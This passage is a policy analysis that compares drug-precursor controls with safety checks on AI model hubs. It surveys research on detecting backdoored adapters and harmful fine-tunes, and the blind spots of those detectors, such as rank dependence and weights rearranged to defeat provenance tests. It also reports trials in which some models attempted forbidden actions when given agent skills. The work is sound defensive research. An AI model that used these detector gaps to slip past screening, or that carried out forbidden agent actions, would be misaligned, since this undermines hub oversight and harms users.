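A company in the EU that exports BMK must keep documents identifying the substance, the quantity, the seller and the buyer for three years. It must also tell its national authority if an order looks suspicious. INCB's *Precursors, Chemicals and Equipment Frequently Used in the Illicit Manufacture* (2025) defines a suspicious order as one of "questionable, dishonest or unusual character" that gives reason to believe the chemical will end up in illicit drugs.

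Before the goods leave, the exporting country's authority notifies the importing country's authority through PEN Online, a pre-export notification system that the INCB launched in 2006. Under the 1988 convention, the notice lists the exporter, importer, substance, quantity, and expected date of dispatch and point of entry. The importing authority can then check whether the customer is genuine, and object if it is not. Exporting countries must send these notices to any government that has formally asked for them, and 122 governments had done so by November 2024.

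Governments objected to 8% of the roughly 34,400 notices sent in the year to November 2024. Most objections were administrative, and most of those shipments eventually went ahead. But the system catches some serious cases. According to the United Nations in Ukraine, authorities used it in March 2025 to stop three tonnes of a fentanyl precursor that had come under international control the previous December.

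PEN Online Light, launched in 2022, carries the same kind of notice for chemicals not listed in the convention's tables. Governments use it voluntarily and can give access to agencies that do not handle listed precursors. INCB's *Precursor and chemical trends in illicit drug manufacturing* (2025), a presentation to the chemical industry, counted about 2,400 notices in the system's first three years. The main system carries more than ten times that number in a single year.

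Police, customs officers and regulators use the Precursors Incident Communication System (PICS) to report seizures, suspicious shipments, drug-making equipment and sites where drug makers have dumped waste. Investigators elsewhere look for the same companies or methods in their own cases. By November 2024, PICS had more than 700 active users in 130 countries and territories, who had shared over 4,800 incidents since 2012.

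The INCB also keeps a special surveillance list of chemicals that illicit drug makers use but the convention does not control. The list includes common derivatives, marks chemicals with no recognised lawful use, and recommends precautions. According to the INCB, only governments can see it.

| Record or message | What it contains | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Company record | Substance, quantity, supplier and recipient | Inspectors, if they ask for it |
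| Suspicious-transaction notice | An order and the reasons for doubting it | The national authority |
| PEN Online notice | A planned export of a listed chemical | The importing country's authority |
| PEN Online Light notice | A planned export of an unlisted chemical | Any participating agency in the importing country |
| PICS incident | A seizure, suspicious shipment or other discovery | Investigators in any participating country |
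| Surveillance list | Unlisted chemicals that deserve attention | Governments, which may alert companies |

### Where the chain is weak

Companies report few suspicious transactions. In 2023, 16 EU member states received 324 notices, about two-thirds of which went to three states. Seven states reported none. The European Commission compares the 324 notices with about 1,900 seizures that year of traditional precursors diverted from lawful trade, or nearly six seizures for every notice. The comparison is rough, because one dishonest customer can account for several seizures, but it suggests that suppliers miss or ignore many suspicious sales.

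Companies told the Commission that reporting suspicious transactions was not especially burdensome, so paperwork does not seem to be the main obstacle. But many companies may not know the rules or recognise the chemicals that illicit drug makers want. The EU has guidelines on spotting suspicious orders and a voluntary monitoring list of unlisted chemicals, but national authorities share them only with companies they trust. A company that sells only unlisted chemicals may therefore never see the guidance on what to watch for.

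Export notices work only if someone reads them. The INCB says that recipients have viewed 85% of the roughly 500,000 notices sent since 2006, which leaves about 75,000 unread. Even when officials read a notice, the shipment may not go where the notice says. France gave notice of a shipment to Libya of 500 kilograms each of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which the INCB believes was diverted inside the EU.

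Officials can compare a planned shipment with the amount that the importing country says it needs each year. This is the closest the system comes to checking whether the trade as a whole makes sense, but it depends on current estimates. More than 45 countries and territories have at least some estimates that they haven't updated in over ten years. Other governments have given estimates far above what they import, so a large diversion could still fall within them.

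The surveillance list has gaps too. In the year to November 2024, PICS users reported 38 chemicals that were on the list and 76 that were neither on it nor under international control, not counting substances used to dilute or bulk out drugs. PICS can help close these gaps, since a chemical that keeps appearing in incidents becomes a candidate for the list.

### The catch-all clause

The power to stop a shipment of an unlisted chemical has to come from a catch-all clause, which lets authorities act when the circumstances suggest unlawful use. A watch list doesn't give officials that power. EU law has one catch-all clause for trade inside the Union and another for trade across its borders. Both let member states empower officials to demand information about orders and enter business premises. The clause for trade inside the Union also covers detaining and seizing goods.

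The clauses have done little about unlisted chemicals. Member states can choose whether to adopt these powers for such chemicals, and the European Commission found that only a few have. Where they have, officials struggle to find enough evidence to use the powers, because handling an unlisted chemical is not suspicious in itself. At the external border, officials can refuse an import or export, but EU law does not let them seize the goods, which does little to deter traffickers.

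The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would allow member states to let their authorities temporarily detain unlisted drug precursors in external trade. The EU's drugs agency would replace the voluntary monitoring list with an information repository covering listed and unlisted chemicals, to help companies recognise suspicious orders. Online marketplaces would have to report suspicious transactions in listed precursors, as suppliers do. The parliamentary committees that backed the draft also want marketplaces to check a seller's authorisation before a listing appears, according to The Brussels Times.

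The stricter border powers would still be optional, so differences between countries could persist. According to the Commission's summary, the new seizure power inside the EU covers only listed precursors. The proposal relies more on listing designer precursors early, which would leave fewer cases for a catch-all clause to cover. It would also end the 15-day wait that gives non-EU countries time to answer an export notice, so some objections may arrive after the goods have left.

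A hub could write its own catch-all clause into its terms of service. The EU's experience suggests that the clause should specify what evidence is enough to invoke it and let the operator suspend a file while testing it, instead of only refusing new uploads. Suspending a file for a few days harms an honest maker less than deleting it. But suspension would help only if the hub acted before many people had copied the file.

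### How a model page names its parent

The model card, the description that accompanies a model, is a hub's nearest equivalent to a chemical company's sales documents. On Hugging Face, the card can begin with a short block of structured information, including a field for the base model. The uploader can name one or more parent models and say whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a compressed copy. If the uploader doesn't specify the relationship, Hugging Face tries to infer it. Some adapter-training software fills in the parent's name automatically.

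Each declaration gives the hub one link between two models. The hub can join these links into a family tree that shows visitors what others have made from a model. The word "tree" is slightly misleading because a merged model has two or more parents, each with its own ancestors.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, August 2025) used such declarations to study 1.86 million Hugging Face models and found families that varied widely in size and shape. From one generation to the next, model cards tended to become shorter and to rely more on templates and automatically generated text. Licences often changed to more permissive terms that the parent's licence did not allow. Uploaders who lose or ignore a parent's licence terms could drop a safety warning just as easily.

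Horwitz and colleagues found that most model pages do not even name a parent model. In March 2025, more than half of the models on Hugging Face had no model card. Some models were trained from scratch and have no parent, so a blank entry does not always mean that lineage information is missing.

Gaps add up over several generations. Suppose 60% of derived models name their immediate parent, and that one uploader's honesty tells us nothing about the next one's. The chance of following a model back through three generations is then:

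0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216

Only about one model in five would have a complete record. Uploaders sometimes name the original base model and leave out the intermediate steps, which identifies the model's family but hides the part of its history that may matter most. For example, a merge made from an uncensored fine-tune of Mistral-7B would appear to come directly from Mistral-7B.

### Working out lineage without a declaration

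An operator can often find a missing parent by comparing weights. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a fine-tuned model stays close to its parent, while two models trained separately from random starting points are far apart. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) used these distances to decide which models were related. It told parent from child by counting unusually large weights, because that count tends to rise or fall steadily during a stage of training. It then used an algorithm to find the family tree that best fitted the distances and the counts.

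Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) developed a more formal test in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. The units inside a network have no natural order, so unit 12 in one model should be no more similar to unit 12 in an unrelated model than to any other unit there. The test measures how well two models match, then repeatedly shuffles the units of one and measures the match again. If the original order matches much better than the shuffled ones, the models almost certainly share an ancestor. The test correctly identified every related pair among 210 pairs of open-weight models. Someone can defeat it by deliberately rearranging a model, so the paper also offers a version that is harder to defeat but lacks the same mathematical guarantee.

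Results on 210 pairs are weak evidence of how a test would perform across a whole hub. Two million models form about 2 trillion pairs, so a test that wrongly linked one unrelated pair in a million would produce about 2 million false links. Comparing each model only with 100 popular base models would cut the comparisons to 200 million and the false links to about 200. That number is manageable, but this method would identify only each model's family, not its immediate parent.

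Other methods need only a model's answers, which helps when a company offers a model online without releasing its weights. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) gave pairs of models the same prompts and counted how often they produced the same next word. They treated two models as related if the pair agreed more often than unrelated models do. Across more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the relationships the method reported were real, and it found 80% to 90% of those that existed. Of 1,000 models that it linked to a listed ancestor, between 50 and 100 would be false positives. An operator could reasonably use such a result to choose which models to examine more closely, but not to remove them automatically.

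Identifying an adapter's base model requires a different approach because software cannot compare an adapter directly with a complete model. The adapter's dimensions narrow down the possible base models, and the accompanying settings file often names one. Loading the adapter with each candidate may show which is correct.

Merges are easier to check if the operator already suspects which models went into them. For a merge W that might be a weighted average of models M₁ and M₂, software can look for the share a that makes the remaining difference as small as possible:

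W − [aM₁ + (1 − a)M₂]

If the difference is almost zero across millions of weights, the suspicion is very likely correct. Without a specific suspicion to test, the software would have to search through an enormous number of combinations. These comparisons would not detect a model trained from scratch to imitate another model's answers, because its weights were not derived from the other model's.

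### What a suspicious-use report might look like

A download from a hub provides much less information than a transaction that a chemical supplier reports. It has no price or quantity, and usually no stated purpose. A useful report would have to describe a combination of files and give reasons for thinking that people use it to cause harm.

The most obvious signal is which components people download together, and an operator could count these pairs. But software that loads an adapter normally fetches the base model too, unless the user already has a copy, so almost every pair would be innocent. The count would also miss people who got the base model elsewhere or downloaded it earlier. It is better suited to deciding which combinations to test first.

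A maker's instructions are more informative because they show what the maker intended. A page may recommend a base model, a companion adapter and a strength for each. Civitai's image pages can also list the files used to make a picture, which gives a public record of a combination and its result. Most such advice only helps users get a better picture, so the operator would need to check what the combination produces.

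The best evidence for a suspicious-order report is a file that reappears after the hub removed it. Someone has already examined the file and given a reason for removing it, and a matching hash shows that the new copy is identical. But the uploader may be an archivist who did not know the reason, or the hub may have removed the original over a copyright dispute. A false declaration of lineage could also support a report, although uploaders often copy an old model card and forget to change the parent model.

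| Signal | Innocent explanation | What would justify a report |
|---|---|---|
| Joint downloads | The adapter needs that base model | The pair failed a safety test |
| Instructions to load files together | The maker is recommending good settings | The page promises an unlawful result |
| Reupload after removal | The uploader is preserving old files | The hub removed the original for serious harm |
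| Wrong parent on the model card | The uploader reused a template | The uploader restores the false claim after a correction |

Suppose a hub removes an adapter that puts a specific actress into sexual images, and someone later uploads the same file under a neutral name, with instructions to use it with a particular base model. A suspicious-order report would list the file's hash, the base model, the instructions, the reason for the first removal and the result of any new test. Another hub could check the hash against its own files without knowing who had downloaded the adapter.

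An automated system on a model hub could easily produce too many reports, whereas chemical authorities receive too few. In early 2026, new uncensored language models were appearing on Hugging Face at a rate of about 4,000 a year. Reporting all of them would produce more than 12 times as many reports as EU authorities received about suspicious transactions in 2023. Most of the models would have some lawful users, and officials might soon stop reading the reports. The system should therefore report a model only if there is some evidence of harmful use beyond its failure to refuse requests.

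### Privacy and sharing between hubs

Records of chemical sales mostly identify businesses, but a model hub's download log can identify individuals and may reveal their health, sexuality or political interests, or the subject of unpublished research. Keeping a record of every download for three years, as chemical companies do with their documents, would create a sensitive archive in order to find a small number of offenders.

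A hub could avoid much of this by reporting files instead of people. It could delete detailed logs after a short time and keep only the number of people who downloaded each pair of files, leaving out pairs that only a few people had downloaded. Uploaders have chosen to publish something, so keeping a longer record of their accounts is easier to justify. Police could seek a downloader's identity through ordinary legal process if a case required it.

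Some reporting duties already apply to hubs. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly if they learn of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety. American law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse images they discover to a national clearinghouse. Neither rule was written for model components. An adapter that can produce an abusive image is not itself an image, and a hub may not know whether anyone has used the adapter.

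Hubs have no publicly known equivalent of PICS. When models of real people that Civitai had banned reappeared on Hugging Face, journalists brought the move to public attention. If Civitai had shared the hashes of the banned files, Hugging Face could have recognised exact copies when they were uploaded and decided whether its own rules allowed them. Each hub would still need to make that decision itself, since automatic removal would spread one operator's mistake to every other site.

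Hubs would also have to decide who could see the shared reports. Keeping the chemical watch lists private has left honest companies without information they need, but a public list of harmful adapters would help people find them. It could also harm the victims, because listing deepfake adapters by their ordinary file names would reveal who they depict. Sharing hashes and a general category of harm would let hubs find copies without circulating the victims' names.

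## Testing combinations and counting false positives

Hubs can share a harmful file's hash only after someone finds that the file is harmful. If the file's page doesn't show this, the hub has to test the file. A hub can test every adapter once or twice, but not in every combination. If harmful files are rare, even a good test will flag more harmless files than harmful ones.

### Counting the combinations

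Suppose 1,000 adapters fit one base model. The number of possible pairs is:

1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500

The number of possible triples is:

1,000 × 999 × 998 ÷ 6 = 166,167,000

Users also choose a strength for each adapter. With just three settings, every pair has nine versions and every triple has 27, so there are about 4.5 million versions of pairs and 4.5 billion versions of triples.

If one test takes a minute on one machine, testing the 1,000 adapters separately would take about 17 hours. Testing every pair at a single strength would take 347 days, and every triple 316 years. A minute is optimistic, since Ma and colleagues sent 400 requests to each of their merged models. Extra machines would help, but the next new adapter would add 1,000 pairs and 499,500 triples. Civitai has reported that people trained hundreds of thousands of new LoRA adapters in a single month, according to *Evaluation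 without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026).

Chemical regulators don't have to test every pair of chemicals in a catalogue, because they start with a known drug and work back to its ingredients.

### What a hub could afford

The simplest way to limit testing is to test each adapter only on the base model its maker names. Most model pages on Hugging Face name no parent model, but image adapters are better documented. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 63,288 of them on a large hub and could identify the family of base models for 98.1%. But a family can include many different models, and an adapter may behave differently on each, so a hub might test each adapter on the family's original model and two popular fine-tunes.

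It could then add the pairs that people are most likely to use. The 50 most downloaded adapters form 1,225 pairs, and makers recommend others on their pages. At one minute per test, running three tests on each of 1,000 adapters and one on each of those 1,225 pairs would take about 70 hours. This would be a reasonable way to look for accidental harm, which affects the most people when the files are popular, but it would do little against someone who deliberately combines two obscure adapters.

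Inspecting the weights without running the model is even cheaper. It may also be the only lawful way to test for some material, because trying to generate sexual images of children is a crime in the United States and elsewhere, even for testers.

### Detectors for hidden backdoors

Most research on scanning language-model adapters looks for backdoors. Ordinary testing is poor at finding them because the tester doesn't know the cue that triggers them. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) instead examines the correction BA that each adapter adds to a matrix. Software can split this correction into separate directions and measure the strength of each. A backdoor is a simple rule linking a cue to a response, so it tends to put an unusually large share of the correction into one direction.

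Their detector takes five statistics from each of four matrices in one layer. They trained it on 400 harmless and 100 backdoored adapters, then tested it on 50 new adapters of each kind. They did this for each of three small models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and the detector made no mistakes.

Fifty harmless adapters are too few to establish a very low false-positive rate. If the true rate were 6%, a test of 50 would still produce no false alarms about one time in 20. On a hub with 100,000 harmless adapters, that rate would produce about 6,000 false alarms. The adapters in the experiment were also more alike than those on a hub, because the researchers made them all and usually used the same layer and rank.

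*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) shows that a detector's accuracy can depend heavily on the base model and the adapter's rank. One statistic, based on the size of the corrections, separated clean from backdoored adapters perfectly on a model with 1.5 billion weights, but its AUC fell to 0.65 on a model with 7 billion. (AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful file above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing.) The threshold for rank 16 missed every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. A hub can read an adapter's rank from its settings file, but it would need a separate set of known examples for each rank and base model.

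Harmless differences in training can also look suspicious. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) flagged two of six clean models because their makers had used different training settings. Adjusting for the overall size of the weight changes removed both false alarms. Khilar also cites TrojAI, a US government research programme, which concluded that weight analysis works best on small models and much less well on large, complex ones.

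A detector that runs the model is easier to reuse. Lelle also added various phrases to the start of a request and recorded which ones changed the answer. This method worked on the larger model without a new threshold. When none of the phrases resembled the real cue, the method still found 83% to 87% of the backdoored adapters in the original set, with no false alarms.

Another scanner, which Khilar uses as a benchmark, found 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms. It relies on models repeating parts of their training data when they generate text freely. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that idea on a model whose backdoor responded to a topic, an obsession with Harry Potter, instead of a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 outputs was related to that topic.

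Speed is less of an obstacle. *EntropyScan* (2026) describes a scanner for models that handle both pictures and text. It takes about 4.4 seconds per model, so one machine could scan 100,000 models in about five days.

### Detectors for harmful image adapters and fine-tunes

Two groups have developed ways to screen image adapters for child sexual abuse material without producing any. Suriyakumar and colleagues, who include researchers at the child-safety organisation Thorn, load the adapter, feed random noise into the model and record its internal activity without turning the result into a picture. They tested the method on real abuse-specialised adapters, which they accessed through authorised organisations. The method detected all of them on three base models.

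It wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary adapters on two of those base models, but 4.21% on the third, FLUX.1-dev. The researchers could use only four samples of noise per adapter on FLUX, compared with 512 on the others, which may explain some of the difference. FLUX is the most common family in the survey by Africa and colleagues, with about 43,000 adapters. If the same error rate applied to all of them, about 1,800 ordinary adapters would be wrongly flagged, and their makers would be suspected of one of the most serious crimes a hub deals with.

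The detector built by Africa and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute uses only an adapter's weights and needs no specialised hardware. They trained it on lawful adapters, themselves trained on faces sorted by apparent age, as a stand-in for the illegal material. It made no confident errors on 627 adapters unrelated to age, which suggests a false-positive rate below about 0.5% for that kind of content. But recognising children's faces is only part of recognising abuse, so the detector used alone would also flag an adapter that a parent had trained on family photos.

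*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes an AI agent that checks language models for harmful fine-tuning. The agent could read the training data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, and run safety tests. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it detected 56.2% of harmful fine-tunes. It detected 19.4% with only a standard set of harmful requests, and 1.4% with only its own questions. Hubs rarely have the training data, so their results are likely to be closer to the lower figures.

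Some of the agent's false alarms were harmless fine-tunes that had lost part of their safeguards by accident. Flagging them is an error if the rule is about the maker's intent, but not if it is about what the model does. A hub therefore can't state a false-positive rate until it has chosen its legal test.

| Detector | What it looks for | Harmful files found | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
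| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | Backdoors in language adapters | 50 of 50 on each of three models | 0 of 50 on each |
| Lelle, by running the model | Backdoors in language adapters | 83–87% with no phrase close to the cue | None at the chosen threshold |
| *EntropyScan* | Backdoors in picture-and-text models | 97.3% | 0 of 96 |
| Suriyakumar and colleagues | Adapters specialised in child abuse images | 126 of 126 | Under 1% on two models, 4.21% on FLUX |
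| Africa and colleagues | Apparent age of the people depicted | AUC of 0.993 | 0 of 627 unrelated adapters, counting confident errors |
| Egler and colleagues | Harmful fine-tunes | 56.2% with training data, 19.4% with a safety test alone | 1% |

The backdoor scanners would pass an adapter that openly removes refusals, teaches a dangerous skill or reproduces an actress's face, because none of these needs a hidden cue. None of the tests in the table covers adapters that are harmful only together. Suriyakumar and colleagues explicitly exclude combinations and merges from their definition, and Africa and colleagues say they have not tried stacked adapters.

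Software could add two adapters' corrections and scan the sum quickly enough to check hundreds of thousands of pairs. But adding two rank-16 corrections usually gives one of rank 32, and Lelle's rank-16 threshold flagged every clean rank-32 adapter. A scan of one layer would also miss harm that comes from two adapters changing different layers.

### Pairwise rules for agent skills

The best measurements so far of what happens when someone checks every pair come from agent skills. A skill is a package of instructions and tools that lets an AI agent do something new, such as read files or send messages. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) downloaded 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry. They labelled each skill with up to eight capabilities and wrote ten rules for dangerous combinations. One rule forbids combining file reading with sending data over the internet,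 because an agent that can do both could leak private documents.

Of the 1,520 skills, 869 broke a rule by themselves. The other 651 formed 211,575 pairs, and 47,075 of those pairs (22.25%) matched at least one forbidden pattern. The labels came from a simple text search, which made many mistakes. For example, it could count a phrase such as "no API keys needed" as evidence that a skill handled passwords or keys.

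Wang and colleagues reviewed 200 of the matches, 20 for each rule. After weighting the results by how common each pattern was, they estimated that only 18.2% of matches were real risks, with an uncertainty range of about 11% to 27%. The share ranged from 5% to 45% depending on the rule. The rule about reading files and sending data produced the most matches, but only 2 of the 20 reviewed were real risks. If a pair's matches are usually either all real risks or all false positives, about 4% of the 211,575 pairs, or roughly 8,600, were risky.

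A risky pair doesn't necessarily lead to harm. In 81 trials with simplified descriptions of skills, the AI models attempted a forbidden action 17 times. The researchers also chose 13 pairs of real skills and directly asked the models to download and run a program. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to do at least part of this in all 39 trials. Across a wider set of pairs and requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in none of 80 trials and Claude Opus 4 in none of 81.

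The skills themselves may have had little effect on whether the models complied. In a separate control experiment, Wang and colleagues gave six models from other companies the same request with and without skills installed. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair, and 11 of 18 with a supposedly dangerous pair.

*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) found a much stronger effect. Single skills led to harm in at most 1.4% of trials on average. Combinations did so in more than 90% of trials with DeepSeek-V4, though less often with several other models. In the trials that combined skills, one skill found a specific target and another acted on it. The two results are compatible if combining parts matters most when one part supplies something the other lacks.

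Installing a second skill leaves the first one's capabilities in place, so *Runaway Reaction* (2026) could prove that if a combination of skills is safe, each skill in it is safe too. One check of a whole set can therefore clear every pair inside it. Adapters' corrections, however, can cancel each other, so ten adapters might pass a test together even though a pair of them would fail it. Skills also come with readable instructions, while an adapter is a block of numbers. The 4% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how many pairs of adapters are dangerous.

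The method is still useful for adapters that a hub can label. A hub could mark some as depicting a real person and others as producing explicit images, then warn anyone who loads one of each on its servers, without testing the pair. Wang and colleagues' version of this check takes less than a millisecond per installation. Their data also support starting with popular files. Of 62 skills that formed a forbidden combination with one popular note-taking skill, only five had 50 or more installations, but those five accounted for more than half of the group's installations.

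### Why most flags may be wrong

Nobody knows what share of uploads are harmful, so the following numbers are assumptions. Suppose a hub receives 100,000 uploads and 100 of them are harmful. Its test catches 95% of the harmful files and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

Harmful files flagged: 0.95 × 100 = 95

Harmless files flagged: 0.01 × 99,900 = 999

Share of flags that are right: 95 ÷ (95 + 999) = 8.7%

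About 9% of flags are right, even though the test classifies 99% of all files correctly. If 1,000 of the uploads were harmful, nearly half the flags would be right. With only 100 harmful files and the 4.21% error rate from FLUX, about 2% of flags would be right, even if the test caught every harmful file.

False positives are a bigger problem when testing pairs. If all 499,500 pairs of 1,000 adapters were harmless, a test that wrongly flagged 1% of them would produce 4,995 false alarms. Each adapter belongs to 999 pairs, so it would appear in about ten false alarms on average. If the hub removed every adapter that had ever failed as part of a pair, it could remove nearly all of them. It should flag the combination and leave the separate files alone unless it has other evidence against them.

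Chemical regulators have an even smaller share of misuse to find. The European Commission's incident figures for 2023 include about 541 tonnes, compared with 10.6 million tonnes of lawful use a year. The same hypothetical test, applied to each tonne, would correctly flag 514 tonnes and wrongly flag about 106,000, so only one flagged tonne in 200 would be part of an incident.

Actual misuse is larger than the incidents suggest. The European Commission reports that making the amphetamines and ecstasy used in the EU in 2022 would have taken 198 to 379 tonnes of key precursors. Authorities seized about 48 tonnes of such precursors that year. But even several times the reported 541 tonnes would be a tiny share of lawful use.

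Regulators cope with the volume of chemicals by concentrating on sensitive ones, unusual orders and customers with no clear purpose. Designer precursors are even easier to police, because a shipment correctly identified as containing one is rarely legitimate.

### Improving the odds

A hub could also limit the test to a narrower category of uploads. Suppose the uploaders of 2,000 of the 100,000 files mention a listed subject or promise to remove refusals on the file's page, and that these 2,000 include 60 of the 100 harmful files. The same test would flag 57 harmful files and about 19 harmless ones, so three-quarters of its flags would be right, but the hub would never test the other 40 harmful files.

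Staged review keeps the wider search but gives flagged files a second test before anyone acts on them. Suppose the second test makes different mistakes from the first, catches 90% of the harmful files that reach it and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. Of the 1,094 files the first test flagged, about 86 harmful and 50 harmless ones would still be flagged.

| Approach | Harmful files flagged | Harmless files flagged | Share of flags that are right |
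|---|---|---|---|
| One test on all uploads | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| Two tests in sequence | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| One test on a narrow category | 57 | 19 | 75% |

The second row depends on the two tests making different mistakes. If both tend to flag adapters made for security professionals, the second will remove few of the first one's errors. Africa and colleagues found that combining their reading of the weights with the random-noise method was more accurate than using either alone, which suggests that each detects something the other misses. A hub could scan the weights of every upload and run the slower test only on files that fail.

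People would still have to review the remaining files, though AI reviewers could reduce the work. In the agent-skill study, two AI models agreed on 159 of the 200 cases, and the human reviewer upheld all of those decisions. The other 41 split almost evenly between real and false risks. A hub could therefore send people only the cases where the models disagree, about a fifth of the total. But the reviewer had seen the models' answers first and may have deferred to them, so the hub should have someone check a sample without seeing those answers.

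Appeals correct mistakes after the hub has acted, so they work best when there are few to correct. If each appeal takes half an hour, reviewing all 999 harmless files flagged by the single test would take about 500 hours, compared with 25 hours for the 50 still flagged after two tests. Some makers won't appeal because they have abandoned their account or don't want to argue with a hub about an accusation of abuse. Their files would stay blocked, including some that researchers or other makers depend on.

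The hub can also use successful appeals to see which kinds of harmless adapter a test keeps flagging, and adjust the test. It won't learn from appeals about harmful files that passed. To estimate how many did, it would need to examine a random sample of unflagged uploads. If only one in 1,000 of those uploads is harmful, a sample of 1,000 might easily contain none, so the hub would learn more by sampling heavily from the categories where it expects harmful files.

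The penalty should depend on how reliable the flag is. When only 9% of flags are right, a hub can justify further tests but not deletion or a report to the police. After a second test and a human review, it could reasonably suspend the file while the maker appeals. If an adapter weakens refusals by accident, a warning that names the base model is enough. A mistaken warning also harms the maker much less than a mistaken deletion.

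## Enforcement and evasion

Lists, licences and tests are all based on the assumption that people do less harm when a component is harder to get. Researchers have checked this for drug precursors by comparing prices, purity and hospital admissions before and after new rules. There is less evidence on model files, but hubs have removed whole classes of adapters since 2025, and several studies have tracked the results.

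### Whether precursor controls work

*Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?* (Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, 2025) reviewed 26 studies of what happened to drug markets after governments tightened precursor controls. It judged 14 of the 37 interventions studied effective and 23 ineffective. Some effects were large. The price of cocaine doubled after one US rule, and the purity of heroin fell by 40% after another. The effects lasted from a few months to seven years.

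Results depended on where in the supply chain a government acted. Five of the ten interventions that targeted wholesale trade worked, compared with seven of the 25 that targeted retail sales. The other two interventions shut down companies that were diverting chemicals to drug makers, and both worked.

One of those closures took place in the United States in 1995. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions related to amphetamines fell by half, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55%, but they found no sign of a substantial drop in property or violent crime. The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests had nearly returned to theirs within eighteen months.

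A temporary effect can still be worth having. If admissions fell by half and then recovered steadily over eighteen months, the total reduction would equal four and a half months of normal admissions.

Some of the other rules failed because they covered chemicals that drug makers weren't using. A 2005 US rule on mixtures containing acetic anhydride had no measurable effect on heroin, probably because makers relied on the pure chemical, although the rule may have kept them from using mixtures as a fallback. Other rules failed because they reached only small producers, or because they cut off one source of supply while another stayed open.

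American limits on cold medicines had both of these last problems. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted sales of medicines that people could use to make methamphetamine. Most made buyers show identification, and many made shops log purchasers. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) compared states that acted at different times and estimated that the laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36%. Production fell by only about 25%, because most of the lost laboratories were small. The study found no change in consumption, drug arrests or price, which suggests that users switched to methamphetamine from elsewhere, particularly Mexico.

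A later study by Freylejer and Orr, included in the 2025 review, supports that explanation. It estimated that the controls more than doubled the cost of making methamphetamine in the United States, but that imports offset 62% to 83% of the effect on its price.

Blemings and Cunningham (2024), in *Temporary gains and permanent costs in methamphetamine precursor control*, concluded that the controls were probably worthwhile at first. Drug makers then adapted, while people with colds still had to put up with the restrictions. A hub could easily repeat this pattern with an access check that inconveniences every researcher for years after the people it was meant to stop have found another source.

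The evidence has serious limits. All but two of the 26 studies track a market over time and look for a change when a rule took effect, so another event at the same time could have caused the change. Giommoni and colleagues rated that risk as high in seven studies. Much of the evidence also comes from one team, led by James Cunningham. In *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets*, Giommoni (2024) examined twelve of the team's studies and found that similar rules had uneven effects and that the team had sometimes disregarded other explanations for sudden changes.

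Twenty of the 26 studies concern the United States, and 23 concern methamphetamine. The most recent intervention dates from 2010, about when designer precursors first appeared, so the review cannot show whether controls still work against makers who can switch to a newly invented chemical. The studies also treat each law as a single package, so nobody knows whether the licences, the records or the inspections were responsible for its effects. This is a problem for anyone who wants to copy only some of these measures.

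### Which conditions hold for model files

The successful interventions took away an ingredient that drug makers needed and could not quickly replace. Cutting off an ingredient is easiest when few companies supply it, substitutes are costly, goods have to cross a border and makers' stocks run out.

| Condition | Precursor chemicals | Base models | Adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | Often true of chemicals that need large factories | True until release | A few large hubs, but thousands of makers |
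| Costly substitutes | Varies by drug | Other public models may do | Most are cheap to remake |
| Physical border | Customs officers can inspect goods | None | None |
| Supplies run out | Yes | No | No |

Methamphetamine makers were vulnerable because few companies carry out the complex, large-scale industrial process that produces their main precursors. Few companies can train a large base model either, but any website can supply the weights once they are public. Adapters have many makers from the start. *Monet* traced its harmful image models to 7,372 developers, of whom only 14 had made more than 100 each.

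Controls disrupted cocaine and heroin for longer than methamphetamine. Giommoni and colleagues suggest that methamphetamine makers can change ingredients or relocate more easily, which may explain the difference. Replacing an adapter that imitates a celebrity is even easier, since anyone with a few photographs and a powerful home computer can train a new one. An adapter that restores a filtered scientific skill could be harder to replace because its maker needs specialist training data, but Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle that would be.

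The last row of the table shows the most important difference. Drug makers eventually run short of ingredients, but people who already have an adapter keep their copies when a hub deletes it. A fair test of a hub's ban is therefore how much harder it becomes for everyone else to get the component.

### What happened when Civitai banned models of real people

Civitai changed its rules twice in a month. In April 2025 it banned several kinds of sexual content, stopped paying for content showing real people and made that content harder to find. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* attributed the changes to pressure from payment processors.

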